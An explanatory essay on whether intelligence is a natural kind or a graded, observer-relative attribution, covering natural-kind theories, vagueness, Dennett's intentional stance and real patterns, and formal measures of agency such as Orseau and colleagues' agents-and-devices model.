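# Is Intelligence a Natural Kind or a Graded, Observer-Relative Attribution?

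## What is in dispute when people disagree about whether something is intelligent?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, solve problems and reach goals under varied conditions. Researchers study it in people and other animals and try to build it in machines, but philosophers and scientists disagree about what sort of property it is. Some hold that intelligence is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects structure in the world, so that what researchers learn about some members will probably hold for the others. Others hold that it comes in degrees, and that whether a system counts as intelligent depends partly on who is describing it and for what purpose.

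A thermostat, a slime mold and a language model can illustrate the dispute. The thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. It has a goal of sorts and corrects its own errors, and a few philosophers have argued that it has something like beliefs about the room. Most people, though, would be reluctant to call it intelligent.

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no nerves. When placed in a maze with food at two points, it first fills the corridors, then withdraws from the dead ends until it is mostly one tube along a short route between the food sources.

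A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes software and solves hard mathematical problems, but it can also wrongly answer a question that a child would get right.

Two observers can agree about every movement and output of all three and still disagree about which are intelligent. They may only be using the word differently, in which case they have little to argue about. But they usually disagree about more than the word, because people who call a system intelligent expect it, for instance, to cope with the next unfamiliar problem and not just the ones they have watched it solve. Whether calling a system intelligent justifies such expectations is a factual question.

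### Degree and observer

The disagreement conflates two questions: whether intelligence comes in degrees or is either present or absent, and whether it depends on an observer. Answering one does not settle the other, as some less contentious properties show.

| | Does not depend on an observer | Depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a sharp boundary** | Being a particular chemical element | Being over a legal age limit |
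| **Comes in degrees** | Temperature | Beauty (arguably) |

Temperature comes in degrees, and a kettle has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) illustrates a gap in nature with chlorine, which has seventeen protons, and argon, which has eighteen, since no nucleus can have a number of protons in between. A voting age of eighteen is an equally sharp boundary, but a legislature set it and could change it. Beauty comes in degrees and seems to depend on an observer, though philosophers who believe in objective beauty would group it with temperature.

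The usual contrast between a natural kind and a graded, observer-relative attribution compares sharp, observer-independent categories, such as the chemical elements, with graded, observer-relative ones, such as beauty. It leaves out properties that are graded but observer-independent, and those that are sharp but observer-relative. Several parties to the debate hold one of these omitted views or something in between. Someone who expects a definite moment at which a machine becomes intelligent, as an atom becomes a different element when it gains a proton, treats intelligence as sharp and observer-independent. But many psychologists treat it more like temperature. They take the general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests, to measure something real that people have more or less of. Computer scientists who propose one numerical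 scale for every possible agent also treat intelligence as graded and observer-independent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties having a mind to how well others can predict a system by treating it as a rational agent, and he sees this as a matter of degree. It is harder to say whether he thinks intelligence depends on an observer, because he holds that the patterns behind such predictions exist whether or not anyone notices them. John Searle holds that a machine computes only relative to someone who assigns symbols to its states, and would call a machine's intelligence observer-relative and a person's observer-independent. A regulator who writes a test score into a rule chooses a cut-off on a graded scale for a stated purpose, as a legislature does when it sets the age of adulthood. This choice doesn't commit the regulator to any view about whether the cut-off exists in nature.

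### Natural kinds, with and without sharp edges

Whether a natural kind needs a sharp boundary depends on which account of natural kinds one accepts. The strictest is essentialism, which Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) breaks into four conditions that essentialists accept in varying combinations. The properties that define a kind must be necessary and sufficient for membership, and they must be associated with the kind in every possible world where it exists. They must also be intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them regardless of its relations to other things, and they must belong to the thing's microstructure. Electrons satisfy all four conditions. Something is an electron if and only if it has a certain mass, charge and spin.

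Essentialists also require kinds to be discrete. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, Brian Ellis, a leading essentialist, argues that if one kind shaded smoothly into the next, people would have to decide where to draw the boundary, so the boundary would not exist in nature.

Intelligence is unlikely to qualify as a natural kind on these terms, since brains and computer chips have no obvious microstructure in common that could serve as its essence. But biological species, long the standard example of natural kinds, also have trouble qualifying. Biologists know of no set of properties that all and only members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster* share. Some essentialists respond by treating ancestry as the essence, which gives up the condition that essences are intrinsic. Ellis keeps the condition and denies that species are natural kinds.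 Khalidi objects that this policy excludes most of the categories that working scientists use, on the basis of a philosophical theory that rests largely on tradition and intuition.

In 1989, Richard Boyd proposed an alternative, the homeostatic property cluster. For Boyd, a kind is a set of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism, and a member need not have all of them. The mechanism is "homeostatic" in that it allows exceptions but keeps them rare. For example, very few people are taller than 2.5 metres. A mutation or a fault in the pituitary gland can make someone that tall, but such height comes with serious disorders that often cause an early death, so these people have fewer children and the population stays within its usual range.

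A natural kind can have fuzzy edges. When one population of animals is slowly splitting into two species, some individuals may have enough of each species' cluster of traits that they belong clearly to neither. Ellis's argument shows that any line drawn between the two species would be a human decision, but not that the clusters themselves are, and biologists study the clusters. Nor does a sharp edge make a category a natural kind. The Internet Encyclopedia's example of an artificial category, "footwear under $100", has a boundary that is exact to the cent.

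Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira wrote in 2010 that philosophers of science had come about as close to consensus on Boyd's account as philosophers ever do. Magnus cites their remark in *NK≠HPC*, where he argues that the popular version of the account differs from Boyd's own. The account seems too narrow to cover every natural kind. Physicists know of no mechanism inside an electron that holds its mass, charge and spin together, and Boyd himself, in his last paper on the subject, denied that all natural kinds are clusters of this sort. Khalidi prefers what Carl Craver called a simple causal theory, which still requires causes to tie the properties together but doesn't require a homeostatic mechanism.

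The difference between them matters for machines. If each kind must have its own mechanism, a brain and a computer that did the same things by different means would belong to different kinds. Khalidi offers male and female as a counterexample to this requirement. Chromosomes determine an embryo's sex in humans, and the surrounding temperature does in many reptiles, yet biologists group males across species and learn something by doing so. A kind that included both people and machines would have to allow mechanisms that differ at least as much.

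### What a kind is good for

Both camps agree that kinds support prediction. The technical term is projectibility, the degree to which a finding about observed members of a group carries over to unobserved ones. Khalidi defines it for pairs of predicates: P is projectible relative to Q when one can legitimately infer from "x is P" to "x is Q". A chemist can infer that a sample melts at 1,560 kelvin from the fact that it is beryllium, but a botanist can infer almost nothing else about a plant from the fact that it has pink flowers. A category can therefore be projectible for one purpose and useless for another, so asking whether "intelligent" is projectible makes little sense without saying what one hopes to infer.

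A category's past success does not by itself show that it will support reliable predictions about new cases. Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word, "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so there is as much evidence for "all emeralds are grue" as for "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds first observed after the date. Defenders of natural kinds answer that "green", unlike "grue", picks out a real similarity. Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a longer record of successful use. "Intelligent" has a long record of use for human beings, but that record does not settle whether the word picks out something that carries over to new kinds of systems.

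A property can be graded and still mark out a kind with members and non-members. Khalidi's example is mass. Quarks and electrons have mass and electric fields do not. Objects with mass have further things in common, such as exerting a gravitational pull, even though their masses vary enormously. But if a laptop and a pineapple each have a mass of exactly one kilogram, we can't infer anything more about either from that shared value. Intelligence might be like this. Whether a thermostat has any intelligence would then be a separate question from how much a language model has, and a particular test score might mark nothing of interest even if intelligence itself were real.

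### Three ways to depend on an observer

"Observer-relative" covers at least three kinds of dependence, only one of which makes intelligence a matter of opinion. The philosopher John Preston distinguishes them in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, which criticizes Searle's argument about computation.

The most radical form of observer-relativity is dependence on what someone thinks. If a soup is delicious to a diner because the diner finds it so, it stops being delicious to that diner when they change their mind. Preston thinks Searle was quite wrong to suggest that whether a machine is computing could depend in this way on what anybody now believes about it. It would also be odd for intelligence to depend on belief in this way, since a chess program plays just as well when its opponent thinks it is unintelligent.

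A property can instead depend on people's purposes, or on something they once did for a purpose. A stone from the beach is a paperweight if somebody uses it as one. Printed paper is money because an official at a central bank gave it that status, and two countries could give the same design different values. Preston puts computers in this group. Their designers must let one voltage stand for 0 and another for 1, and they could have swapped the two without loss. Once they have chosen, "Is this a computer?" has an objective answer, just as "Is this money?" does, regardless of what a particular shopper believes.

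Velocity depends on a choice of description. A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither figure depends on anyone's opinions or interests, and anyone can measure the velocity once the frame of reference is fixed. Some attributions of intelligence look similar. A language model can report this morning's news with a web browser but not without an internet connection. Whether "the system" can report the news depends on whether the browser counts as part of it, and once that is settled, the answer is a matter of fact.

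Dependence on purposes is the hardest of these to assess, because scientists have purposes too. A developmental biologist groups a honeybee larva with a lobster larva, while a zoologist who studies descent groups the lobster larva with the adult lobster. Khalidi thinks these groupings are compatible and can both be real, because people who set out to discover how the world divides up can succeed. He even counts money as a good candidate for a real kind, although it would cease to exist if everyone stopped accepting it. Boyd was more cautious and described natural kinds as relative to a discipline or practice, and therefore not independent of minds. Anjan Chakravartty argues that accounts this permissive amount to conventionalism, the view that kinds do not exist independently of the people who classify.

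Chakravartty has a point that the label "natural kind" now covers too much to support an argument by itself. Projectibility is easier to test because, whatever someone's reasons for choosing a grouping, we can check whether the predictions they base on it are correct.

### Borderline cases

Some systems are borderline cases, in which neither "intelligent" nor "not intelligent" clearly applies even when the ordinary facts are known. The slime mold is plausibly one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes borderline cases from those where someone lacks information. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can work out his body mass index and consult a weight chart. If she is still in doubt after every possible inquiry, her doubt comes from the concept of obesity rather than from her methods.

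Borderline cases do not show that a concept is observer-relative. "Tall" is relative to a comparison group. Naming the group removes that relativity, but "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases.

We can model the unclear region by supposing that each speaker applies a sharp threshold and that the threshold varies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates this for "tall", with thresholds that follow a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimetres then clears the threshold half the time, a man of 185 about 84 per cent of the time and a man of 170 about 2 per cent. The proportion of "tall" judgments rises with height along a smooth S-shaped curve, even though each judgment is a yes or no.

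Vague words also generate an ancient puzzle, the sorites (from the Greek for "heap"). One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle needs an ordered series whose neighbours differ only slightly, with a word that is true at one end and false at the other. Human development supplies such a series for "intelligent":

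1. A human embryo one day after conception is not intelligent.
2. If a human being is not intelligent on one day, the same human being is not intelligent on the next.
3. So a thirty-year-old, some eleven thousand days later, is not intelligent.

The conclusion is false, and yet nobody can name the day on which the second premise fails. The training of a language model has the same shape. It starts from random numbers that produce gibberish, and each step adjusts those numbers slightly. (A person who denies that the finished model is intelligent escapes this version of the puzzle, though not the one about the embryo.)

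In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists three theories among the most popular responses. On the epistemic theory, the child becomes intelligent on an exact day, but nobody can find out which. On the degree theory, "this child is intelligent" becomes truer by degrees as the days pass, from wholly false to wholly true. On the supervaluation theory, the sentence is true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making "intelligent" precise, so in a borderline case it is neither true nor false.

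The degree theory may not work for intelligence, though it seems well suited to it, because it requires an ordering from less to more intelligent that may not exist. Two reddish patches can differ in hue, brightness and saturation without either being redder than the other. An octopus that opens jars and a program that plays only chess may be incomparable in the same way.

Most people find the epistemic theory incredible, and its own defenders concede that it is counterintuitive. Still, on this theory, failing to find a boundary doesn't show that none exists. The theory also leaves open what would fix a hidden boundary. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary. The boundary of "intelligent" would then be as sharp as a voting age and would likewise depend on people, unless one natural division were so much more marked than its neighbours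 that it became the word's boundary by default.

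## How does the intentional stance make intelligence a matter of degree?

Dennett starts from the practical problem of predicting what a thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three ways to do this, which he called stances, and applied each to a chess-playing computer.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts the chess computer's next move from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the observer could trace the electrical effects of a typed move through every component until the reply appeared. Nobody could finish that calculation in practice, so people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns. Someone who knows nothing about chess or programming can still predict that an unplugged computer won't make a move.

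From the design stance, the observer ignores the computer's physical make-up and assumes that its parts work as designed. The parts can be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a single transistor. A programmer with a copy of the code could predict the machine's reply by following the instructions one by one, but the prediction fails if a part malfunctions.

Someone playing against a computer usually has neither the program's code nor the time to study it. The player can instead take the intentional stance, treating the computer as a rational agent that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and asking what such an agent would do. This is riskier, because the prediction now fails if the program has a weakness as well as if the hardware breaks, but it requires no knowledge of how the program works. The player can rarely predict a single move with certainty, but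 can narrow the possibilities a great deal. Dennett estimated in *True Believers* (1981) that, of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

In 1971 Dennett treated the choice between stances as a matter of convenience. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He defined an "intentional system" as anything whose behavior people could predict from the intentional stance, and left open whether such a system really had beliefs. By 1981, however, he argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behavior people can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance.

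### Lecterns and thermostats

This seems to imply that everything has beliefs. Dennett raised the objection himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replied that we learn nothing from this, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

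The thermostat is a harder case, because treating it as an agent that wants a warm room helps someone who has never looked inside one predict what it will do. Dennett puts it at the bottom of a series. It is too generous to credit the thermostat with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so nothing about its internal states ties them to heat.

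Suppose that an engineer keeps improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognize shivering people, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and so leaves fewer plausible accounts of what its states are about. Eventually only one account remains for practical purposes. Dennett is then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room, but he insists that there was "no magic moment" at which it acquired them. People are so much further along the same series that knowing how a thermostat works is very little help in understanding a person.

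Belief therefore comes in degrees in two respects: how many correct predictions the intentional stance yields, and how far a system's connections to the world fix what its states are about. A system can rank high in one respect and low in the other. A chess program is an excellent rational agent on the board but has almost no connection to anything else, which is presumably why Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial". To place it on a single scale with a mouse, for example, we would have to decide how much each respect should count.

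Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who agrees with Dennett on most of this, thinks the series starts too low. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", under which we may explain behavior by beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One rule linking one stimulus to one movement covers everything it does, so we gain nothing by adding that it wants food. But other animals find food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and those episodes may share no stimulus or movement. They share only the fact that the animal could get food and did something likely to get it, so we need the idea of getting food to group them.

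A thermostat fails this test because one rule about temperature and a switch describes its whole behavior. Bennett agrees that talking about beliefs can be more or less justified, but he points out that for some things it can still be not justified at all.

Bennett's condition improves on Dennett's answer about the lectern. An engineer and a child may disagree about whether treating a thermostat as an agent gives them any new predictions, since the engineer can already make them all. But whether a single rule covers the thermostat's behavior doesn't depend on who is looking. Biologists could also apply the condition to the slime mold, by investigating whether one chemical or mechanical rule covers all of its responses or whether the responses have only their results in common. If Dennett accepted the condition, he would have to drop thermostats from his series, but the rest of it would stay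 the same. Bennett also advises him to stop talking of a "stance", because the word makes him sound less of a realist than he is.

### What the Martians would miss

Belief might also depend on the observer in another way. We take the intentional stance towards each other because we can't use physics to predict what people will do, but perhaps somebody else could. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can. They see Wall Street as a cloud of particles and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index. If the Martians never need to mention our beliefs to predict what we do, just as engineers don't need to mention a thermostat's, it may seem that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with limited brains.

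Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. A stockbroker, for example, orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and the Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the market would have carried on in the same way if the broker had dialled with the other hand or used different words, or if another broker had made the call. The Martians could work out the physics of each alternative too, but without the idea of an order for shares they would have no reason to group the alternatives together, and the grouping is a fact about how the market works.

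He makes the same point with a contest. A Martian and a human both hear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. She learns that the caller, someone dear to her, will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating countless other things, including how the car will slow down and avoid a collision five miles away. The human gets it right without knowing about the near miss, which would look like magic to a Martian who has no notion of beliefs and desires.

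Dennett concludes that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it would work is an objective matter. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (Beim Graben, 2018) describes a real experiment at Argonne National Laboratory that resembles the Martians' situation. Physicists applied an alternating magnetic field to tiny nickel spheres floating on water, and the spheres formed snake-like chains. A chain with a plastic bead for a head swam about and picked up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as it did so. The physicists understood the forces involved completely, yet one of them joked that the creature had a very bad temper. Beim Graben infers that a cleverer observer can still use the intentional stance. That seems right, but it gives no reason to think the chains want anything. Describing a chain as hunting supports few predictions beyond more swimming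 and collecting, and the chains would probably fail Bennett's test.

### Real patterns

Dennett said that the Martians would miss a "real pattern", and ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), he explained what he meant by "real". The paper shows six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program made all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. It then added random errors, in a different amount for most of the rectangles. The bars are obvious in some rectangles, but one has so many errors that nobody could tell it from random dots.

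To send one of these rectangles to a friend, you could always list the 900 dots one at a time, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no answer). If the bars are fairly clean, sending the rule and then the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett defines a pattern as existing in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

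He doesn't calculate how much the barcode rule saves, but we can with standard information theory. If a proportion *p* of the 900 dots are wrong at random, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits on average, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The rule itself adds a few more bits.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
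|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 92% |
| 10% | 422 | 53% |
| 25% | 730 | 19% |
| 50% | 900 | none |

Under this definition, a pattern is real if it saves anything at all in describing the data, and the saving can be of any size. Mass is similar, because an object either has mass or doesn't, but objects that have it can have different amounts.

It also separates noticing a pattern from the pattern's existence. If someone converted the dots into a string of letters and digits, we would probably see no order in it, while a creature with different senses might see the order at once. Expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. The experts see patterns in the real positions that exist even when beginners don't notice them.

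Predicting a system from the intentional stance can take far less computation than predicting it from its physical workings. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of about ten trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its behavior perfectly by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of ticks. If the observer realized it was playing chess, they could instead look for White's best move, and would usually be right if the program was good.

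### Two observers who are both right

Observers can also choose different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on which dot will come next. Jones uses the plain barcode and allows for a high error rate. Brown finds some order in what Jones regards as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown may say his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he predicts faster, places more bets and is getting just as rich.

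Jones and Brown can differ in a similar way when they interpret a person. Each attributes a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. The two sets mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will take her own life. When the predictions differ, each interpreter is sometimes right, and each attributes their own wrong predictions to noise. Dennett thinks that both could keep predicting well indefinitely, and that there might be no further fact about which set contains Ella's real beliefs.

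The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much interpretations can differ. Switching scales doesn't change a weather forecast, whereas Jones and Brown make different predictions about Ella. An observer chooses between their interpretations on practical grounds, such as how much effort a prediction is worth and how serious a mistake would be.

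Dennett's account claims less than many realists want. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that correspond to them, like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thinks Fodor may turn out to be right about the brain, but that the pattern in people's behavior is real either way. He also doesn't think that every interpretation is equally good. Observers can choose between successful interpretations, but whether an interpretation succeeds doesn't depend on them. For example, astrologers see elaborate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

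### Mistakes and puppets

Taking the intentional stance means assuming that an agent is rational, but people make mistakes. Stephen Stich raises this problem in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), a reprint of an essay he wrote before "Real Patterns" appeared. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. We assume that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. If only ideally rational agents had beliefs, we couldn't say this about him, and psychologists who study errors in reasoning would have nothing coherent to study.

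Dennett sometimes suggested that evolution keeps such lapses rare. Stich replies that natural selection favors useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling its last meal will have many false beliefs about food, but avoiding those foods may help it live longer.

Stich is more sympathetic to another answer he finds in Dennett, which is to start with ideal rationality and then adjust for a particular person's known weaknesses. The betting example shows how this could work. Jones assumes that the boy adds correctly and allows for some errors. Brown notices that the boy goes wrong whenever he has to carry a digit, so he can predict most of the errors too. Brown's description is longer but leaves less noise. The definition of a real pattern doesn't mention rationality, so a real pattern can include predictable mistakes.

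It is harder to say what the standard of rationality is. Should a frog believe that there is a fly to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth? Stich doubts that any general theory could decide. He thinks that in practice we compare others with ourselves, so we can easily describe mistakes we might have made but are baffled by other mistakes. If so, we should expect trouble describing language models, partly because we compare them with ourselves and no human has their combination of strengths and weaknesses.

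Stich also argues that what happens inside a system matters. Dennett had conceded that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered that they were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Yet the puppets would be just as predictable as before, so on Dennett's definition they should still be believers. A defender could reply that the pattern is real but the believer is the Martian at the controls. This reply is sensible, but it makes the source of the behavior relevant, not only the behavior. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers every question from a huge look-up table, raises the same difficulty for intelligence.

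### From belief to intelligence

A beginner and a grandmaster both have beliefs about the chessboard and both want to win, so having beliefs is not the same as being intelligent. But we already assume some intelligence when we take the intentional stance. When we predict that an opponent will find the best move, we assume the opponent is able to find it. Dennett described psychologists who talk of messages in the brain as taking out a loan of intelligence, since something has to understand the messages, and he held that they must eventually describe a mechanism that needs no such understanding. This suggests a graded notion of intelligence, in which a system is more intelligent if we can rely on it to do the sensible thing on a wider range of problems, or on harder ones.

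A weak chess player can't work out the best move and so can't predict what a strong program will play, but can predict with great confidence that the program will win. A highly intelligent system's results may therefore be very predictable even though its actions are not. But to predict results in this way, we need to know what counts as success. The rules of chess define it, but most of life has no such rules, so the prediction again depends on what the observer counts as success.

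Devin Curry's *Street Smarts* (2021) argues that to be intelligent, in the everyday sense, is to be better than most at solving the intellectual problems that some interpreter considers worth solving. His main example comes from Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 per cent of the children have parasitic illnesses. The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well the children understood the herbal medicines they use to treat themselves and others. The children's scores did not correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and correlated negatively with their scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schooling. Many families there place little value on formal schooling and regard a bright child as one who leaves school for an apprenticeship.

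A schoolteacher from California might judge such a child unintelligent while the child's uncle judges her intelligent. Curry holds that neither is wrong. It is an objective fact that she is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher, and there is no further fact about which she really is. He gives a similar explanation for the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. As societies industrialized, people came to value and practise the sort of thinking that earns high scores on the tests, so someone who outscores a grandparent is not simply smarter.

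In Curry's relativism, the interpreter chooses only which problems count towards intelligence. That choice depends on the interpreter's purposes, as in the paperweight example, but a person's ability to solve those problems doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An uncle who overestimates the child's ability to treat an illness has made an ordinary mistake.

One could accept all of Curry's evidence and still resist his conclusion. The uncle and the teacher may be using one word for two abilities. If so, they don't disagree, "intelligent for her uncle" means only "good at the things her uncle has in mind", and each ability could be as observer-independent as height. Curry also leaves open whether a single mechanism, such as working memory, underlies every variety of intelligence that people recognize. If one does, the various abilities might have much in common that neither the uncle nor the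 teacher had thought about. Curry's claim is about what people mean when they call each other smart, and the Kenyan findings support that claim better than they support any claim about the abilities themselves.

Alan Turing gave the observer a different role in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behavior, or see little plan in it, we are little tempted to think it intelligent. Two people may therefore judge the same object differently.

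Turing's view fits with Dennett's if the two involve predictions from different stances. Turing's observer stops seeing intelligence on learning to predict the machine, whereas Dennett's observer finds a mind by predicting it. A programmer who can follow a chess program's every step is using the design stance and may well not be tempted to call it intelligent, while an opponent who knows nothing of the code is. On Dennett's view, a programmer who considered only those steps would be overlooking something, like the Martians, since the program plays equally well against the programmer and the opponent. Turing may have meant more than that people's reactions differ. He called the idea of intelligence "emotional" rather than "mathematical", which suggests that he thought the reactions were part of the concept. That would bring intelligence closer to the deliciousness of a soup than Dennett or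 Curry would allow.

### A scale without a judge

The biologist Michael Levin wants a scale that doesn't depend on the judge's reactions. Bioengineers can now combine living tissue with designed materials and software, and the results resemble no natural species we might compare them with. In response, Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) proposes a framework that treats cognition as a continuum, with no division between systems that have it and systems that don't, and uses experiments to determine where each system falls.

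In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), Chis-Ciure and Levin turn intelligence into a number. They regard an organism as searching a space of possible states for a solution to some problem, and compare what the search costs it with what a blind search would cost:

search efficiency = log₁₀ (cost of a random walk ÷ cost to the organism)

A score of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means that it does ten times better.

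For example, suppose a key is in one of 1,000 drawers. Someone who opens drawers at random, keeping no record, will need 1,000 tries on average. Someone who opens them in order will need about 500, for a score of 0.3. If the drawers are labeled in alphabetical order and the searcher knows the right label, they can check the middle drawer, rule out half of the remaining drawers each time, and find the key in at most ten tries, for a score of at least 2.

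This measure is entirely graded, but it aims to be objective. Once we have fixed the problem, the costs and the blind search, the score is a matter of fact, whether or not anyone finds the searcher impressive. But the score depends on how we fix them. If we decided that even a blind searcher should never open the same drawer twice, the blind search would need only about 500 tries, and the alphabetical searcher's score would fall from 2 to 1.7. The score depends on a choice of description, as a velocity depends on a choice of reference frame. Physicists can convert a velocity relative to the train into one relative to the track, but there is no obvious way to convert a score for finding keys into a score for playing chess, so a higher number in one problem need not mean more intelligence than a lower number in another.

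The formula also doesn't determine which things to measure. A ball rolling into a valley reaches the bottom far sooner than a random walk would, so it would get a high score if we counted it as searching for the lowest point. Excluding the ball requires a further condition. Bennett's would work, because a single rule about slopes and gravity covers everything the ball does.

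## Can observer-relative attribution be made precise?

Dennett described the intentional stance without giving a formula for when it is worth taking. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) gives one. From a record of a system's behavior and an observer's starting assumptions, the formula calculates the probability, for that observer, that the system is an agent. Changing the assumptions shows how much the result depends on them.

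### Agents and devices

A device description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". An agent description gives a goal, such as "keep the room close to the setting", and leaves the observer to work out what would achieve it. The two descriptions of a thermostat are about equally simple, so it is a borderline case. A device description of the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because Newton's laws directly explain why it follows a parabola, whereas someone who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain that path.

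The calculation has four steps:

1. The observer lists possible device descriptions and gives each a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each description makes the observed outputs more or less probable, given the inputs. The weighted average of these probabilities, *D*, measures how well devices as a group predicted the behavior.
2. The observer does the same with a list of goals to get *G*. An agent with a given goal takes one of the best available actions most of the time and makes a mistake with probability ε. Nobody needs to know ε, because the formula averages over its possible values.
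3. Before looking at the behavior, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each.
4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives P(agent) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device responds only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each situation, there are about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

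They report each result as a negative log likelihood, the natural logarithm of a probability with its sign reversed. Lower scores are better, and a gap of *d* between two scores means odds of *e*^*d* to 1. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the odds that the triangle is an agent are *e*^6.85 to 1, or about 940 to 1.

| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Odds |
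|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon makes many mistakes, but the formula still favors treating it as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple rule about walls would have led the triangle there. This partly answers Stich's worry about the boy who gives the wrong change, since the formula allows for imperfect agents.

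The odds are also much higher for this clumsy triangle than for the efficient one, which makes them a poor measure of how much agency each has. They measure the observer's confidence, which tends to grow the longer the observer watches. The average saving per move would be a better candidate.

The random path gets a probability of 0.92 of being a device, but this is misleading because the formula has to share the probability between "agent" and "device" even when both are bad descriptions. Giving each of the four moves a probability of a quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description's score. So neither description is more compact than a list of the moves, and by Dennett's definition neither captures a real pattern.

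### The same path with opposite verdicts

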